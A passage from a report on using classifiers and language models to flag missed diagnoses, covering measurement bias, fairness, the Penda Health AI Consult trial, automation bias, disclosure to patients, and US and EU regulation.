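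Suppose physicians miss 100 diagnoses in each of two patient groups, and the hospital records an error only if the patient returns there. In the first group 80 patients return, and in the second only 50 do. A classifier that flags 60% of the recorded errors in both groups appears fair, but it has caught 48 of the 100 errors in the first group and 30 of the 100 in the second. A model trained on these records will also assign lower risk to the second group.

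Linked state data or insurance claims recover some of the return visits missing from a hospital's own records. They can't identify errors in people who never sought care again. Finding those errors requires phoning a sample of patients or checking death records.

### Whether error rates and performance differ between groups

Few studies compare rates of reviewed diagnostic errors across patient groups. In the ten hospitals that Tabaie and colleagues studied, reviewers found errors at similar rates in women (59 of 830, or 7.1%) and men (67 of 874, or 7.7%). However, they found errors in 38 of 429 Black women (8.9%) and 11 of 310 White women (3.5%). The rate for Black women was 2.5 times as high, and by a rough calculation the true ratio could lie between 1.3 and 4.8. The published table repeats the women's totals by race in the men's column, so it doesn't allow the same comparison for men.

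This gap is worrying but has several possible explanations. Most of the patients had died, the figures don't account for age or illness, and Black and White patients may have gone to different hospitals among the ten, with different reviewers.

Tests of the models themselves show smaller differences. In *Aspiring to clinical significance*, the AUC was 0.92 for Black patients, 0.88 for White patients and 0.83 for Asian patients, with overlapping plausible ranges. It varied more by illness than by race, falling to 0.58 for people with heart failure. The study did not report results by language, although the share of English speakers was one of the largest differences between its departments.

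Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for White patients in their silent run. Wong and colleagues also found that no group's results differed much from what its sepsis rate would predict. But Sepsis-3 counts only patients for whom someone ordered cultures and antibiotics. Because of this selective labels problem, the AUC can be excellent for a group in which clinicians often miss sepsis, so equal AUCs are weak evidence that the model is equally safe for each group.

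### Comparing sensitivity when errors are few

Marks and colleagues found 39 missed opportunities in diagnosis in 288 records. Only 27 of the patients were Black and 5 were Asian, so the average rate would give about four errors among the Black patients and at most one among the Asian patients. If a model catches four of five errors in a group, its true sensitivity for that group could be anywhere from 38% to 96%.

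To distinguish a sensitivity of 80% from one of 60% reliably, a hospital needs about 80 confirmed errors in each group. If 6% of triggered records contain an error, physicians would have to read about 1,350 records per group, which would take more than 110 hours at five minutes each. Hospitals can reach that number by combining several years of records, pooling with other hospitals that use the same review form, or reviewing a larger share of the records from smaller groups and correcting for this in the analysis.

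When a patient group has few recorded errors, a statistician can pull its uncertain estimate towards the overall average. Suppose a model catches 80% of errors overall but only two of five among patients who needed an interpreter. Adding ten imaginary errors at the overall rate, eight of them caught, gives 10 of 15, or 67%. The choice of ten is a judgment, and too large a number would hide a real gap, so the hospital should also publish the unadjusted figure of two of five.

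Some comparisons need far fewer confirmed errors. Error-free records are plentiful, and 500 per group are enough to estimate the share wrongly flagged to within about three percentage points. A hospital can also change only the recorded race, sex or language in a set of notes and run the model again. If the scores change, the model is using that detail, and physicians can judge whether its use is medically justified.

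## Acting on a flag, and the harm of wrong ones

A reviewer of past visits can spend an hour on a flag, but a physician who gets one before a patient is discharged has minutes and is caring for several other patients.

### Reviewing a past visit

The first person to read a flagged record should check whether the patient is still in danger. In most flagged cases, clinicians have already corrected the diagnosis during the later hospital stay. But some triggers detect missing care, such as an abnormal test result that nobody has followed up, and in the Veterans Affairs review about half of that trigger's flags were correct. A patient with a suspicious X-ray and no biopsy needs a phone call that week, before anyone discusses who made the mistake.

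The other cases can wait for a full review by physicians who did not treat the patient. If they confirm a missed opportunity, a colleague should tell the clinician, preferably in person and with the record open. Clinicians often have no other way to learn what happened. The conversation can change the reviewers' conclusion, because the clinician may remember, for example, that the patient refused a scan.

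One case rarely justifies changing how a department works. But after confirming 20 missed strokes, the department can sort them by the step that failed. If nobody watched the patient walk in 12 of them, it can add a walking test to the discharge checklist for dizzy patients. Counting how many of those patients have a test on record then shows within weeks whether staff have adopted the change.

Counts of confirmed errors are a poor way to rank physicians. The hypothetical classifier from the section on rare errors would find about 166 errors a year in one department. If the department had 20 equally careful physicians, they would average about eight errors each, but by chance alone the unluckiest would probably have about 14 and the luckiest three or four. A hospital that used these counts in performance reviews would mostly penalize physicians for bad luck, and it would make reviewers even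 more reluctant to record errors against colleagues.

### Whether a lawyer can obtain the review

US states have peer review laws that keep much of this work out of malpractice suits, though the laws vary widely. Federal courts often do not apply them to federal claims. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 adds national protection for material that a hospital assembles to report to a patient safety organization, which collects and analyzes such reports from many providers.

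The federal protection does not cover the medical record itself or documents the hospital keeps for another purpose. Florida's constitution gives patients access to records of adverse incidents, and in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that the 2005 act does not protect incident reports that state law requires.

A hospital should therefore decide where to store flags, scores and review forms before it runs its first search, and keep them out of the patient's chart. This will not hide the facts, because a patient's lawyer can still obtain the original notes and have an expert or a language model read them. Warnings issued before discharge are harder to protect because they are part of the patient's care, and a log showing that a physician dismissed one may well become evidence.

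### Acting before the patient leaves

A physician who receives a warning can take a second look, order a test, admit the patient, or send the patient home and arrange a call. These responses differ greatly in expense and burden, which matters because most warnings will be wrong.

In California, 0.12% of patients whom emergency departments sent home after dizziness were admitted with a stroke within 30 days, or about 12 in every 10,000. A warning that caught 80% of these patients and wrongly flagged 10% of the others would flag about 1,010 of the 10,000, about 10 of them correctly. If every flag led to an MRI scan, departments would do about 100 scans for each correctly flagged patient, and some of these patients' scans would show nothing because the stroke had not happened yet.

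Re-examining the patient costs far less than a scan. A physician can watch them walk and check their eye movements in about five minutes, then order a scan only if something is abnormal. Admission is the most expensive response and carries risks such as hospital infections. A phone call the next day suits a vague flag, such as a raised risk of admission within 14 days, but comes too late for many strokes.

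Barish, Auerbach and Ranji (2026), in *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis*, advise hospital physicians to form their own diagnosis before asking a language model, and not to use one in time-sensitive emergencies. This is opinion, but the advice to diagnose first agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that people did worse on cases the AI got wrong when they saw its suggestion first. The advice about emergencies is hard to apply to warnings before discharge, because the diseases most worth catching are the urgent ones.

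### A randomized trial in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and works without a physician. The clinics use AI Consult, in which GPT-4o reads the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a copy of an NPR story, describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. A yellow box flagged his raised heart rate, which was already in the notes, with a prompt to check his heart. When she did, she heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

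Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested the tool in a randomized trial that assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was expert-judged treatment failure within 14 days, such as death or unresolved symptoms. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common with the tool.

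| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Death or hospitalization | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 0.85 | 0.67 to 1.08 |
| Correct antibiotic use | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |

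The trial found no clear benefit to patients. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%), a slightly higher raw rate with AI. The 23% decrease in the NPR story comes from the adjusted odds ratio, which accounts for the clinic and the officer. Some adjustment was needed because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 90 patients saw an officer with the tool and 585 saw one without it, while at another, 1,088 saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. If treatment fails more often at the second clinic, the raw comparison is biased against the tool. Still, the trial is weak evidence of benefit because the direction of the result depends on the adjustment.

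The notes improved, but the experts graded what the officers had written, and a tool that points out gaps in notes will produce fuller notes whether or not the care changes. The researchers found little difference in the particular decisions they examined. Officers with the tool identified slightly fewer people at risk of diabetes, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study at the same clinics, reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors across 39,849 visits. The study was not randomized, and its reviewers also worked from the documentation.

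Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. By a rough calculation, that is enough to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.8%. Emergency department trials would also have to be large. Showing that a warning halves the 0.12% rate of stroke admissions after dizziness would take about 78,000 dizzy patients, roughly as many as Kerber and colleagues followed.

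### Good advice ignored and bad advice followed

The trial's expert panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 521 of these, the officer had followed only part of the advice or none of it, so the problem lay mostly in how officers responded to the advice.

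*Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96% of drug warnings. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, a 2017 study by Jessica Ancker and colleagues, found that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit. A warning about a missed diagnosis appears on the same screen as other alerts, so a hospital may need to switch some of them off before adding it.

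Clinicians can also accept bad advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024, when officers had to press a button to get advice from an earlier version of the tool. Physicians judged that the advice in 115 visits (7.8%) contained a harmful recommendation, which was a major concern in 37 of them. Most of the harmful recommendations involved the wrong medication or left out an important possible diagnosis. Officers fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 67 of the 115 visits.

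In 118 visits, about a fifth of those where the officer's own notes already contained a risk, the tool removed or reduced that risk. Most existing risks therefore stayed, while the tool's harmful advice reached the final notes more than half the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, and follow-up found no patient who had been harmed. Reviewers considered 99% of the tool's management advice consistent with local guidelines, but its net effect on safety was much smaller than its high ratings suggest.

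Some of the wrong advice came from local conditions. The model treated a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 meters. A test at sea level would not have exposed this error.

### When no flag appears

People also make mistakes because software gave no warning. Current guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. This bias can lead to errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because nothing prompted them.

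Errors of omission can cancel out a tool's benefit. Suppose physicians recognize 80 of 100 strokes unaided, and the software catches half of the 20 they miss, for a total of 90. If the physicians come to rely on it and recognize only 60 themselves, the software catches half of the other 40 and the total falls back to 80.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) suggests that physicians may become less able to find precancerous growths on their own after they start using AI. The Polish study compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after centers began using it for other procedures. The share in which physicians found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed.

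In a review of past visits, the equivalent mistake is to treat an unflagged record as proof of good care. The triggers in one department could have been catching anywhere from 20% to 100% of its errors. If patients start returning to a different hospital, flags will fall and the department will seem to improve. The error rate in a random sample of records, including unflagged ones, is a better measure of progress.

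### Trials of hospital warnings and follow-up calls

A few randomized trials have tested warnings and follow-up in hospitals, mostly for purposes similar to flagging diagnostic errors. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues tested Epic's original sepsis model in the emergency department of MetroHealth in Cleveland, showing the warning to clinicians and pharmacists for some patients and hiding it for others. Among 598 patients, the median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warning and 3.0 without. Over the next 28 days, patients in the warning group spent 24.1 days alive and out of the hospital, compared with 22.5 for the other group. These results are better than the model's poor AUC elsewhere would suggest, perhaps because a pharmacist was there to act on the warning.

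The best evidence that a warning can save lives comes from a Taiwanese trial in which Lin and colleagues (2024) alerted physicians when a model classified a patient's electrocardiogram as high-risk. Among 15,965 patients in emergency departments and wards, 3.6% died within 90 days with the alerts and 4.3% without them. These patients were already under a physician's care, so the trial is not direct evidence about people who are about to go home with the wrong diagnosis.

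Follow-up after discharge has had less success. Dhalla and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of a Postdischarge Virtual Ward on Readmission or Death*, used the LACE score to select high-risk patients leaving hospitals in Toronto. A team then looked after half of them for several weeks by phone, at home and in a clinic. Within 30 days, 21.2% of that group had been readmitted or died, compared with 24.6% of those who got usual care, a difference that may be due to chance. Biese and colleagues (2018) had nurses phone older people after they left an emergency department. Among the 2,000 patients in the trial, 15.5% of those assigned a call returned, were admitted or died within 30 days, compared with 15.2% of the others.

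In the earlier example of a feedback loop, nurse calls prevented three in ten admissions, much more than either trial supports. The effect in Toronto may have been smaller partly because the score picked out high-risk patients, whose readmissions Havranek and colleagues found are less often preventable.

### Telling the patient about an old error

When a search finds an error from two years ago, the hospital has to decide whether to tell the patient. That decision doesn't arise until someone has reviewed the flag, because most flags are wrong and a letter about a possible mistake would frighten people needlessly.

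The case for telling patients about confirmed errors is strong. The patient may still be taking medicine for a disease they never had, or may need a test. They may also have limited time to claim compensation, and they have an interest in knowing what happened to them. But reviewers disagree about many cases, some errors did no harm, and news of an old mistake may make a patient avoid care. Managers may also worry about lawsuits, and a hospital that must disclose every error it finds has a reason not to search for them.

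Existing duties to tell patients about an error depend on the harm it caused, however the hospital discovered it. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, has required them since 2001 to tell patients about unanticipated outcomes. Pennsylvania requires written notice within seven days of a serious event's occurrence or discovery. Since 2014, England's statutory duty of candour has applied once a provider becomes aware of an incident that caused moderate harm or worse. A confirmed error from an old record can fall under any of these rules if it seriously harmed the patient.

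Physicians do not always follow the rules on disclosure, particularly for errors that patients would not notice. In Gallagher and colleagues' 2006 survey of American and Canadian physicians, *Choosing Your Words Carefully*, 81% said they would definitely disclose an error that was apparent to the patient, compared with 50% for a less apparent one. A search of past records will mostly find the less apparent errors.

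The University of Michigan's health system went further than most, telling patients about errors and offering compensation. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims there fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient visits. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the program may not explain the whole drop, but the feared rise in lawsuits did not happen. A sensible policy, set before the search begins, would be to tell patients about every confirmed error that harmed them or still affects their care.

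### When US law treats the software as a medical device

US law does not count decision support software as a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyze medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and test results. It must offer recommendations to a health professional without directing them. The professional must be able to check the basis for a recommendation instead of relying on it. In its non-binding guidance, the FDA considers that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because the user has no time to check.

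The table applies the FDA's published examples to uses in this field. The middle column is an interpretation that a developer would need to confirm with the agency.

| Use | Likely status | Closest FDA example |
|---|---|---|
| Alert that a patient may have a stroke or sepsis | Device | The same alert |
| Prediction of admission for heart failure | Device | Prediction of heart failure hospitalization |
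| List of tests to consider before discharge, with reasons | Not a device if the physician can check the basis | Prioritized list of diagnostic tests |
| Risk of admission for any reason, used to plan calls | Unclear | Falls between heart failure prediction and population health management |
| Search of past visits for safety staff | Probably not a device | Administrative support |

The last row relies on a separate exclusion. The law quoted in the FDA's *Step 2*, part of an online guide for developers, excludes software for the administrative support of a health care facility, including "information about patient populations" and population health management. The exclusion does not mention quality review, but it is the nearest fit. The argument is weaker if the hospital also uses the search to call patients back for treatment.

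A tool can count as a medical device even when the decision it supports is not urgent. The FDA gives the example of software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, which is a device because the physician is not told which information it used, how the test data were separated from the training data, or which variables drove the recommendation. Many classifiers that produce only a risk score would count as devices for the same reason.

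The FDA loosened its rules in January 2026 without seeking public comment. Under the 2022 guidance, according to the National Law Review, the agency treated any risk score for a specific disease as a device output. It now does not intend to enforce device requirements on software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

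More changes may follow. In August the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper drew hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*), and AI is among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, the FDA has also asked how to improve the safety of software that is not a device, including how to monitor alert fatigue and over-reliance. That question may matter more here, since much of the software that searches past records will never go through device review.

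Responsibility is also in dispute. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible because developers are best placed to evaluate their tools. Barish and colleagues hold that the physician remains responsible for the decision. Developers know the model, but only the hospital can see how often its own flags are right, so neither can be solely responsible.

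Models that hospitals build themselves pose a further regulatory problem. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb argues that Congress should write separate rules for models that academic medical centers develop and use. He thinks such models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated.

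### European rules

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about an individual patient's diagnosis or treatment is generally a device in class IIa or higher, and an independent body must assess it. Software that flags a possible error before a patient is discharged would fall in this group. Software that searches past records only to improve the department probably would not, because it is not meant to help diagnose or treat a particular patient.

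The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, adds further requirements. It treats AI in devices that need an independent assessment as high-risk, which brings duties on risk management, data quality and human oversight. Annex III also lists high-risk uses outside product law, including triaging emergency patients and monitoring and evaluating workers' performance. A hospital that searches old records to learn about its systems may stay outside the high-risk rules, but one that uses the results to judge individual physicians could fall within them, even though the software is not a medical device.

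The EU amended the act in 2026 to give companies more time. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the Annex III rules now apply from December 2, 2027, and that a second group of high-risk deadlines follows in August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a note updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year of full effect. The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system was not delayed and took effect in August 2026. It would matter to a hospital that used software instead of a nurse to phone patients after discharge.

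### Reporting the software's own errors

In August 2026 ECRI, an American patient safety nonprofit, opened its reporting network to errors involving AI (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Health care providers can report risks from any AI tool, including software that the FDA does not regulate as a device.

The network will probably receive many more reports of false flags than of missing ones, because a physician notices a warning about a healthy patient but has no reason to report a warning that never appeared. Staff reports miss most diagnostic errors for the same reason. A hospital can find more of the missing flags by checking, for each error its reviewers confirm, whether any software was running at the index visit and what it displayed. The report should include the model version, the threshold or prompt, the data available to the model at the time and what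 the clinician did next, so that another hospital can tell whether its own system would make the same mistake.
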